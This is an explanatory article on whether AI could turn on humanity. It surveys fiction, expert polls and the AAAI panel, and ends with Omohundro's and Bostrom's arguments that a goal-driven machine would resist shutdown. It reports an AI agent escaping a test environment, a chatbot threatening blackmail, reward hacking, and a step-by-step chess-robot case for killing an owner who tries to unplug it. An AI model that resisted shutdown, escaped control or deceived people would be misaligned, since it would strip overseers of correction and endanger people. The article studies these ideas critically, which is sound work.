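# Could robots turn on humanity? The Terminator scenario and what experts have said about it

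## What is a Terminator-style scenario?

A Terminator-style scenario is one in which an AI system turns against people on its own account and uses robots or weapons to kill or subjugate humanity. The name comes from *The Terminator*, a science fiction film that James Cameron directed in 1984, and from its sequels. More than forty years later the film is still the usual comparison when a real AI system misbehaves. In July 2026, after an AI agent from the company OpenAI had broken out of its test environment and hacked into the startup Hugging Face, The Star's *'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (2026) set the incident beside Cameron's screenplay. (An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, where a plain chatbot only answers questions.)

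In the films, the United States military hands its strategic defence to Skynet, a computer network developed by the fictional company Cyberdyne Systems. Skynet learns quickly and becomes self-aware. Its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it responds with a nuclear attack. *Terminator 2* (1991) explains that Skynet fires at Russia, correctly expecting that the Russian counterstrike will destroy its enemies in America. Most of humanity dies, and Skynet builds an army of robots to hunt down the survivors. Some of these robots, the Terminators, can pass for human. When a human resistance breaks Skynet's defences in 2029, Skynet sends a Terminator back in time to kill the resistance leader's mother before he is born. The scenario that people argue about does not include the time travel.

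### From Čapek's factory to Skynet

The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced both the word "robot" and the robot revolt in *R.U.R.*, a play he wrote in 1920. He took the word from *robota*, the forced labour that serfs owed their masters. His robots are creatures of artificial flesh that a factory assembles like cars. Today a robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically, whether or not it looks human, such as a vacuum cleaner that steers itself around furniture. Skynet is software, an AI agent that commands robots, so strictly speaking it is not a robot itself.

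By the second act of Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, robots do most of the world's work and much of its fighting. A robot named Radius, who has a better brain than the others, refuses to take orders and says he wants to be "master over people". Soon an organisation of robots seizes the world's firearms, telegraphs, radio stations, railways and ships. In leaflets, it orders every robot to kill all mankind, spare the factories and go back to work.

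In the play, the factory's managers argue about what went wrong while they wait to die. Dr. Gall, the scientist, confesses that he secretly altered the robots to make them more like people, and he thinks they now hate everything human. Helena, the general manager's wife, admits that she asked him to do it. She had hoped that robots who were a little more human would understand people better and stop hating them. Her husband replies, "Nobody can hate man more than man." But Busman, who keeps the accounts, calculates that Gall altered only a few hundred robots, about one in every million. He blames the total number of robots instead. Customers kept ordering them and the company kept supplying them, so he thinks they were bound to become stronger than their makers sooner or later.

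The first robot revolt came with two rival explanations. Gall believes the machines rebel because they have acquired something like a human will. Busman can explain the revolt without one, since people built their own replacements and made themselves dependent on them. Popular Science's *Robots Are Evil* traces the whole genre of killer-machine stories back to Gall's explanation, and criticizes later readers for taking literally what Čapek meant as an allegory of class conflict. Čapek would have had some sympathy with that criticism. After a public discussion of the play in London, he replied that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots", as quoted in Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*.

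Isaac Asimov, the American science fiction writer, was tired of the plot by 1940. He thought that stories in which robots destroy their creator had become stock, and he set out to write about robots that came with safeguards, as other tools do. His three laws of robotics first appeared together in the story "Runaround" (1942). A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders, unless they conflict with that rule. And it must protect its own existence, unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two. (He later put a further law above these, forbidding harm to humanity as a whole.)

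Asimov's laws keep humans safe mainly because of their order. A robot values its own survival, but only after human life and human orders. Skynet reverses these priorities. When its operators order it to shut down, it kills most of humanity to avoid obeying. Asimov considered this possibility in his story "Robot Dreams", in which a robot dreams of a world where the first two laws have vanished and only the rule of self-preservation remains, without exceptions.

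Asimov's plots are usually about how the laws go wrong, and he did not offer them as a working safety system. In *Isaac Asimov’s Laws of Robotics Are Wrong* (2009), Peter W. Singer, a security scholar who had just published a book on military robots, recalled a story in which robots commit genocide without breaking the laws because they count only one group of people as "human". Singer also objected that engineers did not know how to build such laws into a machine, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks had told people who asked about his company's products. He added that the military, which paid for much of the research, wanted robots that could kill, would refuse orders from strangers and had no concern for their own existence.

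The genocidal robots illustrate what researchers now call misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intended. An AI system can be misaligned without hatred or self-awareness. The robots in that story have no grudge and kill because their makers gave them a bad definition.

Cameron's film moved the revolt from the factory to the nuclear command system and changed the motive from Radius's desire to rule to Skynet's fear. A soldier in the film explains that Skynet came to regard everybody as a threat, "not just the ones on the other side". Popular Science points out that Skynet acts from fear and a lack of empathy rather than malice, and that this coldness makes the story feel more feasible than most. The same article describes Skynet as a combination of several myths: that the machine is conscious, that it is brilliant, and that it is also superbly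 good at mining, manufacturing and war. This criticism of the film also suggests a useful way to analyse it.

### The claims inside the story

Someone who asks whether *The Terminator* could really happen is asking at least five things at once:

- A machine acquires aims of its own, which nobody gave it on purpose.
- Those aims conflict with human survival.
- The machine commands physical force.
- People cannot stop it.
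- Humanity dies out or ends up under the machine's rule.

The film runs through all five in a few minutes, so they feel like one event. They can come apart at every joint.

A machine might develop an aim its designers never intended without coming into conflict with people, because the aim might be harmless. In Čapek's play, Gall's more human robots include not only Radius but also one built in Helena's likeness. She wanders about as if in a dream and is no good for work. Gall considers her a failure, but she doesn't threaten anybody.

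An AI could use physical force without robots. Skynet does its worst damage with missiles that people built and pointed at each other, and it relies on Russian officers to fire half of them. The robot army arrives only after the war has killed most of Skynet's potential opponents. Someone could therefore find humanoid soldiers absurd and still worry about the rest of the plot.

The claim that people cannot stop the machine describes what AI researchers call loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace an important AI system. In the film this happens within moments, through violence, while in *R.U.R.* it takes years and the robots have little to do with it. Universities petition for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse, and governments want more robots for their armies. When Helena asks whether anyone has demanded a complete halt, Gall says that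 people would stone anyone who tried.

Researchers use the term existential risk for a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its own future. By this definition, the 1984 film depicts an extreme catastrophe but not an existential one, because the humans win in 2029 and so their loss of power is not permanent. The robots in Čapek's play go further and leave only one man alive, a builder they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

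Some people, including Cameron, accept some of these claims without the others. He told *Rolling Stone* that he still sees a danger of "a Terminator-style apocalypse", as quoted in GamesRadar's *James Cameron thinks AI "superintelligence" is one of three "existential threats"*. He described AI joined to weapons systems, possibly including nuclear ones, in a war that moves too fast for human decisions. That scenario requires force and a loss of control, but not a machine that wants anything.

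The claim that a machine could command physical force can also be split by type of weapon. Edouard Harris, a co-founder of the security company Gladstone AI, suggested in Scientific American's *Has AI Already Brought Us the Terminator Future?* that governments are less likely to give AI control over nuclear weapons than over conventional ones. On that view, a machine might well command conventional weapons, but probably not nuclear weapons, which Skynet used.

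Reports that an expert "believes" or "dismisses" the Terminator scenario, such as the 2009 magazine poll of eight people, can be ambiguous. An expert who answers no may be rejecting the robot army, the hostile motive, or only the date.

### Singer's four conditions

In May 2009, as *Terminator Salvation* was reaching cinemas, the online magazine *Slate* asked Singer whether the film's robot revolt could come true. By then the American military had, by Singer's count, more than 7,000 drones and more than 12,000 ground robots, while the forces that invaded Iraq in 2003 had only a handful of drones and no ground robots. His answer, *Gaming the Robot Revolution* (2009), lists four conditions that would all have to hold before anything like Skynet could take over.

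To turn on humanity, the machines would need a survival instinct or a will to power. Skynet, for example, attacks in self-defence. Singer saw little reason for anyone to install such a drive, since armies buy robots so that they lose machines instead of soldiers. An American officer had told him that nobody has to write to a robot's mother when it dies.

The robots would also need to be more intelligent than people while lacking empathy and ethics. Singer said machines might eventually become that intelligent but did not consider it certain, citing his own robot vacuum cleaner, which could not work out how to get out from under the sofa. He also mentioned engineers in "social robotics" who were trying to give machines the kinder human qualities.

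A robot army would also have to fuel, repair and reproduce itself without human help. Singer's example was the Global Hawk, a drone that could take off by itself, fly 3,000 miles, search for a target for 24 hours, return and land. People on the ground still had to refuel it, repair it and update its instructions.

Finally, humans would have to lack any useful fail-safe for overriding the machines or influencing their decisions. Singer hoped that a generation that grew up watching Terminator films would see why fail-safes are needed. He also repeated a joke among roboticists that the software would probably crash at the moment of the uprising.

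These conditions do not exactly match the five claims above, as the requirement that robots maintain themselves shows. Čapek's robots do not meet it, because they cannot make new robots without the inventor's manuscript. The managers expect the robots to submit once they understand this, and Busman reckons that without the formula no robot will be alive in twenty years. But Helena has burnt the manuscript, and the robots storm the factory anyway. Robots that depend on people may therefore still massacre them, even if the robots later die out as a result. They need to be self-sufficient only to establish a lasting regime.

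Singer himself raised the main objection to his list, which is that a superintelligent machine, one far more intelligent than any person, might find a way around each barrier. Skynet manipulates and blackmails humans into doing what it needs, which would take care of fuel and repairs for a while. It also rewrites its own software, and Singer thought this might not be so far-fetched, given the research then under way on programs that evolve or teach themselves. For the fail-safes, he could have added an example from *Terminator 3*, in which the heroes go looking for Skynet's central computer and find there isn't one, because the program has already copied itself onto thousands of servers.

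If the objection is right, all four conditions are more likely to be met together. Suppose, for illustration, that each has an even chance of being met, independently of the others. The chance of all four is then one in sixteen, or about 6 per cent. But if a sufficiently intelligent machine could secure its own upkeep and defeat any fail-safe, those two conditions would follow from the others. Only motive and intelligence would still be in doubt, and the chance would rise to one in four.

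The objection seems weaker against the condition about motive. However clever a machine was, if it had no drive to survive or to rule, it would have no obvious reason to acquire one. Singer replied that machines that develop by learning may not turn out as their makers wish, since humanity produced both Gandhi and Hitler and nothing guarantees that machines will evolve to feel only compassion. That leaves open whether a hostile drive could arise without anyone building it in, and much of the later argument about AI risk depends on the answer.

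Singer also doubted that warnings from fiction do much good. H. G. Wells imagined an "atomic bomb" in a 1913 anti-war story, and the idea helped guide the scientists who later built one. More recently, the military asked a robotics firm whether it could design a robot like the Hunter-Killers from *The Terminator*.

He preferred to use *The Matrix* as a comparison, as he had already hinted in an April 2009 interview, *The 3 Laws May Not Be Enough To Guide Robot Warriors*. He meant it as a metaphor for people so enmeshed in technology that they can no longer do anything important without it, though few of them understand it. He thought machines would not need to plot a takeover in that situation. Busman gives a similar explanation in *R.U.R.*, that people can lose control of machines even if no machine intends to take over.

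## What did technologists and science fiction authors say in the 2009 poll and others like it?

*h+ Magazine* covered transhumanism, the movement that wants to improve human bodies and minds through technology. In May 2009, around the time Singer answered much the same question for *Slate*, it asked eight roboticists, AI researchers and science fiction authors whether a "Terminator-like scenario" was possible and, if so, how likely it was.

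What follows relies on two conflicting second-hand accounts of their answers. Futurismic's *Is a Terminator scenario possible?* is a blog post that summarizes the article in one paragraph. The other account is *Terminator Salvation Opens Well, Scientists Not Impressed*, a discussion on the technology site Slashdot in which the user destinyland posted a summary and another reader counted the votes.

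### Eight answers, counted two ways

According to the writer at Futurismic, the respondents agreed that a super-intelligent Skynet was "highly unlikely" to wake up spontaneously and start wiping people out. The writer was a little alarmed that they did not call it impossible. The respondents also expected a future full of robots, some helpful and some warlike, with destructive humans probably directing the warlike ones.

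The Slashdot reader had a different impression, counting three of the eight as saying yes, four as saying no and one as giving no answer. The comments in the table are the reader's shorthand, not the respondents' own words.

| Respondent | Vote | Comment the reader noted |
|---|---|---|
| Ben Goertzel, AI researcher | Yes | None |
| Bob Mottram, roboticist | Yes | Nowhere near it yet. People will slowly replace themselves with machines, lose their function and their interest, and then die or be killed |
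| John Weng, AI and robotics researcher | Yes | It will happen soon |
| Anette Hosoi, engineering professor at MIT | No answer | A T-1000, the shape-shifting robot of *Terminator 2*, is likely |
| Daniel H. Wilson, roboticist and author | No | Remote-controlled terminators will arrive soon |
| David Brin, science fiction author | No | It makes an uninteresting story |
| J. Storrs Hall, writer on AI and nanotechnology | No | There is no reason for it |
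| Vernor Vinge, science fiction author and mathematician | No | About as likely as an alien invasion |

Only three of the eight votes were yes, but the reader thought the article leaned towards yes because of who had voted which way. According to the reader, the people who built working AI systems all said yes, the academics said it was unlikely and the science fiction writers said no. On this account, people who worked more closely with real machines took the danger more seriously.

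This pattern doesn't hold up well. Weng, a professor at Michigan State University, said yes, while Wilson, who had a doctorate in robotics, said no. The reader also counted Hall as a science fiction writer, but Futurismic gives that label only to Brin and Vinge. If Hall is counted as a technologist, the technologists split three to two, with Hosoi abstaining.

Both accounts may still be fair to the answers, because the magazine had asked two questions in one. Someone who thought the scenario possible but very unlikely could count as a yes for the Slashdot reader and also be part of Futurismic's consensus. Mottram answered yes, but a strict count of votes for Skynet might leave him out. In the future he described, people make themselves superfluous before any machine harms them, which is closer to Busman's explanation of the revolt in *R.U.R.* than to Skynet.

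Vinge answered no because he doubted the film's plot, not because he was sceptical about machine intelligence. He had popularised the idea of a technological "singularity", the point at which machines more intelligent than people change the world beyond anyone's ability to predict it. According to destinyland, he thought old-fashioned nuclear annihilation was a greater threat to humanity. He was still worried about it four years later, when *MADness* (Vinge, 2013) singled out war between great nations as a danger that was both likely in the next few decades and capable of destroying civilisation.

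Hosoi's comment about the T-1000 is easier to understand given her research. She and her colleagues later developed a wax and foam material that can switch between hard and soft, and MIT News compared it to the same film robot. Her prediction was about what robots could be made of, not whether they would rebel.

The summary by destinyland gives some of the other answers without names. One person said that "of course" an uprising was possible. Another wondered why an intelligent network would waste resources on personal combat, and an engineering professor called two-legged robots largely impractical. Those two objections apply to Skynet's humanoid soldiers but not to its missiles.

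According to both accounts, several respondents worried about people misusing robots. In destinyland's summary, one roboticist thinks armies will inevitably use robots in war, and another warns about criminals, cults and other "non-state actors". The summary ends with the remark that the thing to fear in the foreseeable future is "not unethical robots, but unethical roboticists".

Several Slashdot readers thought the warning focused on the wrong groups. One pointed out that robots, like tanks and air forces, turn money and industrial capacity into overwhelming force, which makes them a typical weapon of states. Others added that states have killed far more people than criminals and cults have. The first reader conceded that once robots were common, non-state actors would get them too, much as they now use cars for car bombs. The disagreement is about which people to fear, and neither argument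 depends on robots having a will of their own.

*h+ Magazine* returned to the subject with a narrower question in February 2010, when it published *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) had surveyed specialists at a conference on artificial general intelligence about when machines would reach human level. Ben Goertzel, who co-wrote the article, had voted yes in the Terminator poll.

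### The AAAI panel and its critics

A larger group of AI researchers had discussed the same fears a few months before the poll. In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, set up a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, co-chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 members, including the two chairs. Among them were the prominent AI researchers Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz and Sebastian Thrun, and Margaret Boden, who had written widely on AI and the mind.

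Science fiction was part of the reason for the panel, though no science fiction author sat on it. AAAI's description of the panel's task mentions films about intelligent machines that escape human control, Asimov's laws and Vinge's writings on the singularity. AAAI also asked the members to respond to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences".

After several months of email and phone calls, members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, in California. The chairs liked the symbolism of the site, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA, but they saw no comparable emergency. The biologists had met during a moratorium on their own experiments, whereas AI researchers openly called progress in their field somewhat disappointing.

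The chairs published an interim report that August, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009). It described overall scepticism about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, about a coming singularity, and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The subgroup that had studied these fears suggested telling people outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It also wanted the public to hear more about AI's benefits and to pay attention to nearer-term problems.

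The members still wanted more research on how to check the full range of a complex computer system's behaviour, so that it would produce fewer surprises. Some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion, so that researchers could work out how likely it was. Another subgroup discussed people, organisations and hostile governments that might use AI maliciously, for example in computer viruses that learn about their victims for a long time before acting. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such case at the time, but the panel thought it wise to prepare. The technologists in the magazine poll had also worried about misuse.

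The interim report is less useful as evidence about the Terminator scenario than its list of members would suggest. It includes no vote, so "overall" scepticism could mean near-unanimity or a modest majority. It recommends sharing the reasons for scientists' comfort but doesn't give them.

At least one panel member, David McAllester, held views that sound much less comfortable. He chaired the subgroup on pace, concerns and control, and in July 2009 he discussed the singularity with the computer scientist Lance Fortnow. Fortnow's blog post *The Singularity* (2009) reports that McAllester thought computers would definitely out-think humans eventually, possibly within a couple of decades. Before that, he expected people to be able to converse easily with computers, and then a computer to improve itself, with the improved version doing the same again. This last step is the intelligence explosion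 that most of the panel seems to have doubted. Fortnow's post doesn't say, though, that McAllester expected the machines to attack.

(Fortnow himself disagreed with McAllester. He believed that people have a self-awareness and a kind of reasoning beyond the capability of any machine, and that there would never be a singularity.)

The *New York Times* put the Asilomar meeting on its front page in July under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", and Fortnow thought the article read a bit like bad science fiction. A month later, the panel chairs' own report described scientists who were sceptical that machines would get out of hand. As with the magazine poll, the same opinions had been summarised in both alarming and calming ways.

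In a set of slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that in 2009 the panel saw no great urgency. Warnings about risk had come from outside the field, and members found them too alarmist and perhaps overhyped. Five years later, many AI researchers felt differently, which Selman attributed mainly to machines finally starting to see and hear. He noted that in 2005 Stanley, the driverless car that Thrun's team had built at Stanford, drove around "blind". He also said that nobody had predicted the success of deep neural networks, and that many researchers had already moved away from neural networks when it came.

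The panel's calm had therefore depended partly on a judgement about the speed of progress that was out of date within five years. The members may still have been right about a robot revolt, but anyone who quotes their opinion should give its date. Selman also reported that more researchers now saw human-level AI approaching, but that they had no consensus on what to do about it.

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had objected to the panel's advice well before that. In *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* (2010), he quoted its recommendation to tell the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". He grouped the panel with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who had also offered reassurance.

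Hibbard agreed that films like *The Terminator* are unrealistic, and he was willing to accept that humans might never lose control of their machines. Still, he thought this should not reassure people much, because intelligent machines would serve humans, "but not necessarily all humans". He expected their owners to use them in ways that threatened other people with mass unemployment, the loss of privacy, unstable financial markets and "unassailable robot armies supporting dictators".

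Hibbard had a deeper worry about inequality. People differ much less in intelligence than artificial minds could, since engineers can build those in any size. If people could buy larger brains, the rich would become more intelligent and use that intelligence to get richer, so nobody born poor could catch up. The most intelligent minds might speak languages that ordinary people could not learn. Children and animals already have a different legal status from adult humans, and Hibbard feared that less intelligent people might one day have one too.

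He was a little unfair to the panel, which had discussed malevolent governments and called for vigilance, but he identified a real weakness in the proposed outreach. Scientists who tell people that robots won't rebel are addressing the scenario in the films, not the danger of a dictator whose robot army obeys him.

### Internet experts and computer professionals

An earlier and much larger poll points against the Slashdot reader's guess that people who work with real machines worry more. The Pew Internet & American Life Project, a research group, ran it with Elon University between November 2005 and April 2006. *The Future of the Internet II* (Anderson and Rainie, 2006) reports the answers of 742 people, more than half of whom had been online since before 1993. The respondents reacted to seven scenarios for 2020, including one titled "Autonomous technology is a problem".

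In that scenario, software agents and automatic control remove people so completely from some activities, such as surveillance and security, that "technology beyond our control will generate dangers and dependencies". Nobody recognises these dangers until it is too late to reverse them. Forty-two per cent of respondents agreed with the scenario, 54 per cent disagreed and 4 per cent did not answer.

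These figures do not show what internet experts in general believed. The organisers emailed people they had chosen, wrote to the members of several technology organisations and encouraged participants to invite colleagues. Anderson and Rainie said that the sample was not representative, and they gave no margin of error. According to the Pew Research Center's online edition of the report, 19 per cent of the respondents described themselves as research scientists and 11 per cent as technology developers or administrators. Others were journalists, business leaders, futurists and activists.

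The written comments are more useful because many respondents signed them. According to the Pew Research Center's summary, the most dismissive comments came mostly from people who wrote code or ran networks. Many engineers and computer scientists disagreed with the scenario, often because of the words "impossible to reverse". Many sociologists, government workers and network policy makers thought parts of it deserved serious discussion.

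Fred Baker, who chaired the board of the Internet Society, wrote that computers would not be completely out of control until they could stop people from unplugging them. Pekka Nikander of Ericsson Research argued that any technical change can be reversed as long as humans control the police and other armed forces, although reversing it might take an economic collapse. Seth Finkelstein, an anti-censorship activist and programmer, called the scenario "the AI bogeyman" and said it was always about twenty years away. Hal Varian, an economist at Berkeley and Google, thought it was a great plot for science fiction but didn't see it happening.

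Leigh Estabrook, a professor at the University of Illinois, wrote that humans always have control but often choose to give it up. Her example was an airline agent who says the computer won't allow something, when people decided to program it that way. She added that she could equally well have agreed with the scenario. Henry Potts of University College London expected automated control to have unwanted effects, since stock market software had already caused some, but he did not fear "robots looking like Arnold Schwarzenegger".

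Agreeing or disagreeing therefore revealed little about a respondent's view of Terminators. Estabrook and Potts were both discussing a loss of control in which no machine has hostile aims. Paul Saffo, a forecaster, came closer to the film when he predicted that intelligent machines would eventually treat people as pets, though only some time after 2020. The scenario would have been hard to score even in 2020, because it describes dangers that nobody has noticed yet.

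The readers of KDnuggets, a website for people who analyse data, got four options to choose from. KDnuggets' *Singularity* (2009) was a poll that the site ran in August 2009, soon after the *New York Times* article about Asilomar. It collected 144 votes:

- 42 per cent said machines would never become smarter than humans.
- 10 per cent said they would, and would be our friends.
- 4 per cent said they would and would be dangerous, so governments should ban some AI research now.
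- 44 per cent said they would, but that a worldwide ban on AI research was impossible.

In all, 58 per cent expected smarter machines, but the poll does not show how many of them were afraid. The only option that mentioned danger also called for a ban, so readers who expected danger but opposed a ban, or thought one hopeless, had to choose another option. Many of the 44 per cent may have been in that position, or they may have just thought that research would continue.

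KDnuggets had asked a related question in its 2002 poll *When will robots be smarter than humans*, and 49 per cent of 361 voters answered "never". The share who ruled out smarter machines was a little lower in its 2009 poll, but the two polls had different options and different volunteers, so the difference is weak evidence that people changed their minds.

### What happened when reporters asked

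Reporters who phoned a few experts or heard them speak at conferences found no more agreement than the pollsters did. The Los Angeles Times' *Be afraid* (2012) described a panel of robotics experts at the South by Southwest festival in Texas who disagreed about whether machines would soon take over the Earth, but agreed that hardly anything could stop the advance of AI.

In the same year the science news site Live Science published interviews with two computer scientists for its series on the plausibility of science fiction. Live Science's *Science Fiction or Fact* begins with Shlomo Zilberstein of the University of Massachusetts, who said that the technology to build a system that could destroy the world already existed. He thought people were protected because no nuclear power would hand its missiles to a computer that might have a bug. He expected autonomous weapons to have narrow abilities,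 such as watching a stretch of border and perhaps shooting, and not to replace generals. He would not rule out doomsday but was "personally not that worried".

Michael Dyer of the University of California, Los Angeles, was less hopeful. He expected machines as smart as people within a couple of hundred years, and he thought they would eventually replace humans, perhaps not peacefully. In one of his examples, a robot factory stops following human orders. People order the power station to cut off the factory's electricity, but the robots that run the station refuse. People then try to stop deliveries, but the lorry drivers are robots too.

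Dyer's story answers Baker's comment about the power plug, since people can pull a plug only if they can still reach it. But Dyer doesn't explain why the robots in the power station and the lorries would all side with the factory, which is the part that most needs explaining. The editors rated the "robopocalypse" two out of four for plausibility, because they thought military leaders and companies probably wouldn't be stupid enough to give so much autonomy to such dangerous systems. Dyer and Zilberstein did not vote on this rating.

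Two years later, a reporter approached academics and robotics professionals about the subject for Business Insider's *Scientists Are Afraid To Talk About The Robot Apocalypse*, which TheJournal.ie republished in July 2014 as *Is a Terminator-style robot apocalypse a possibility?* Four big names declined to talk. A fifth person, who would speak only on background, said people in the field feared for their credibility if they discussed such things in public and thought others had already explained the topic well enough.

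Most of the people who spoke on the record did not expect a war between humans and machines. Louis Del Monte, a physicist and author, thought machines were more likely to try to turn humans into cyborgs. Andra Keay, who ran the industry group Silicon Valley Robotics, did not expect a head-on conflict but thought machines could make the world worse if people ignored the economic and ethical changes they bring. Jorge Heraud, asked whether the future would look like *Terminator*, said it would be much more subtle and told the reporter to think of C-3PO, the fussy robot in *Star Wars*.

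Frank Tobe, who edited the business publication *The Robot Report*, was more worried. He wanted limits on robots straight away and described the choice as "Superman or valet?" He preferred the valet but feared that governments, defence departments and lobbyists would prefer Superman. Ryan Calo, a law professor who studies robotics, suggested that one warning sign would be robots becoming better at many kinds of task and more aware of their surroundings.

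The four refusals are hard to interpret because the background source's explanation fits two readings. If these researchers kept quiet because they found the idea silly, the article makes the field look more worried than it was, and if they were worried but afraid of looking foolish, it makes the field look less worried.

### Polls that companies paid for

Some of the most striking percentages come from polls that companies commissioned. In 2015, CWJobs, an online job board for IT workers, paid the polling firm YouGov to question more than 500 people in the industry. BetaNews' *Over a quarter of IT workers believe Terminator's Skynet will happen* reports that 27 per cent believed the Terminator plot and Skynet could become a reality, which is a weaker claim than the one in its headline.

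Another answer from the same people suggests how weak that "could" was. Only 13 per cent said that technology could destroy the Earth, and 44 per cent of those named AI as a cause, which is roughly 6 per cent of the whole sample. Another 25 per cent thought technology would save the world, and 66 per cent of those gave AI as one of the ways, for instance through robots that protect people. That is about 17 per cent of the sample. By these figures, nearly three times as many IT workers expected AI to help save the world as expected it to help destroy it. The other main group, 57 per cent, thought technology would do neither.

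The public gave a far higher figure when SQS, a software-testing company, surveyed 2,000 British adults aged 18 to 65. International Business Times' *Rise of the Terminator?* reported that 62 per cent believed killer robots would become reality. SQS reminded people that films and television series show intelligent robots that malfunction and kill humans, then asked how far away they felt "we are from the technology depicted in the films". Of those who answered, 45 per cent said likely, 17 per cent very likely and 9 per cent very unlikely.

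"Likely" doesn't clearly answer a question about how far away something is. It could mean that the technology is coming, that it will malfunction or that it will kill people. A robot that kills through a malfunction has not necessarily turned against anyone. Concern rose to 72 per cent among people who said they understood AI and were interested in it, contrary to the pattern among Pew's engineers. But Pew's respondents were judging whether people would lose control of technology by 2020, while the British public was judging whether robots might break down and hurt someone.

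SQS also had something to gain from the result, since a company that tests software benefits when people doubt that software is safe. Its chief executive said that the study showed "extreme perceptions regarding the overall safety of AI products". The company that released *Terminator Salvation* on DVD and Blu-ray ran an informal survey of Canadians to promote the discs. WHE's *Leading Futurist Predicts Technology that Many Candians Say they Want to Avoid* presented the results alongside predictions from the science fiction author Robert J. Sawyer. Many of the Canadians expected artificial intelligence to become real, and almost as many said it was the technology they least wanted to see. Sawyer predicted that computers would be as powerful as the human brain within ten years.

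## Why would a machine turn on people, and could they switch it off?

Singer saw little reason for anyone to give a robot a survival instinct, but researchers who worry about AI turning against people rarely assume that anyone would. They think a machine could be dangerous without feelings, either because its makers gave it the wrong goal or because staying switched on would help it achieve almost any goal.

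### Three motives

Skynet attacks out of fear, and Čapek's Radius wants to be master. Both motives are emotional, so a sceptic can reject both stories by denying that software has emotions.

Real software has produced hostile words. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), a review of the evidence on advanced AI with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes how an early version of a leading chatbot told a user, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". Nobody had intended this, but a program can produce a threat without resenting anyone. The report defines worrying abilities, such as deception, by a system's outputs and their effects, and makes no assumption about whether AI is conscious. By that definition, Skynet could deceive people without being conscious.

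A wrongly specified goal is a less dramatic motive, and researchers have produced small examples of it in the laboratory. In one experiment, people gave AI systems feedback on their answers. The systems got better at convincing people that the answers were correct but no better at giving correct ones, because people had rewarded whatever looked true to them. In another, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

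Asimov's genocidal robots and an agent that walks past a coin were both following faulty instructions, but only the robots had the power to kill.

The remaining motive is self-preservation as a means to an end. The machine avoids being switched off because it can't finish the job if it is off. Unlike a wrongly specified goal, the goal here may be exactly what the maker asked for, and may look harmless.

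(A person could also instruct an AI system to escape human control. The safety report mentions malice as a possible reason, along with the belief that people should have less control over AI and emotional attachment to a chatbot. A machine that follows such an order isn't turning on people on its own account, but its victims might not notice the difference.)

### Why a chess robot might resist the plug

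At a conference on artificial general intelligence in Memphis in March 2008, the roboticist Ron Arkin ended a talk on the ethics of military robots by suggesting that some listeners might prefer to hear about chess machines. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro replied in his own talk that chess machines could be harmful too. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript, gives a short version of his paper "The Basic AI Drives". The argument about shutdown runs like this:

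1. A robot's goal is to win as many games of chess as possible. It chooses whichever action it predicts will lead to the most wins.
2. If someone unplugs the robot, it wins no more games. Its own calculation therefore gives a very low score to any future in which that happens.
3. Actions that keep it plugged in score higher, although nobody mentioned plugs when writing the goal.
4. If the robot predicts that its owner will keep trying, stopping the owner permanently scores higher still. The goal counts only wins, so murder costs nothing.

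The murder comes from a later, blunter version, *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), in which he responds to roboticists who reassure nervous visitors by saying, "We can always unplug it!"

Omohundro derived other "drives" in the same way, meaning tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly counteracts them. The robot would have a reason to rob banks, because money would buy chess books and tutors. It would have a reason to copy itself, because the copies would keep winning if someone destroyed the original. It would also resist an owner who wanted to make it play draughts as well, because it would then play less chess. He did not think the outcome was inevitable, and he recommended building machines with cooperative goals and making them subject to laws, as people are.

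The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into two general claims. In *The superintelligent will* (Bostrom, 2012), the "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If so, a chess robot would not necessarily abandon its goal of playing chess as it became more intelligent. The "instrumental convergence thesis" holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these are useful to all of them. Someone who did not know a machine's final goal could then still predict that it would resist shutdown.

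These arguments depend on the machine comparing possible futures and always picking the best by its own measure. Many programs don't work this way, but Omohundro argued that powerful systems would move in that direction. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, wasting time and money, and others could exploit this. A system that could redesign itself would have a reason to remove such inconsistencies. But this argument applies only to a system that is both able and free to redesign itself, and a company could sell a very useful AI that was neither.

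The philosophy paper *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes one of the drives, arguing that rationality does not require an agent to protect its goals from change. If the chess robot gives up chess, it no longer has the goal of winning, so it isn't failing to do anything its goals require. If this objection works, the robot needn't resist the draughts update. It could still resist being unplugged, since the objection applies only to preserving goals.

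### The coffee argument

In a 2019 Scientific American article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, argued that people fear a robot takeover because they mistakenly associate intelligence with dominance. The two went together in human evolution, they wrote, because intelligence helped individuals among our often violent primate ancestors to gain status and reproduce. But they saw intelligence itself as a tool that "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do".

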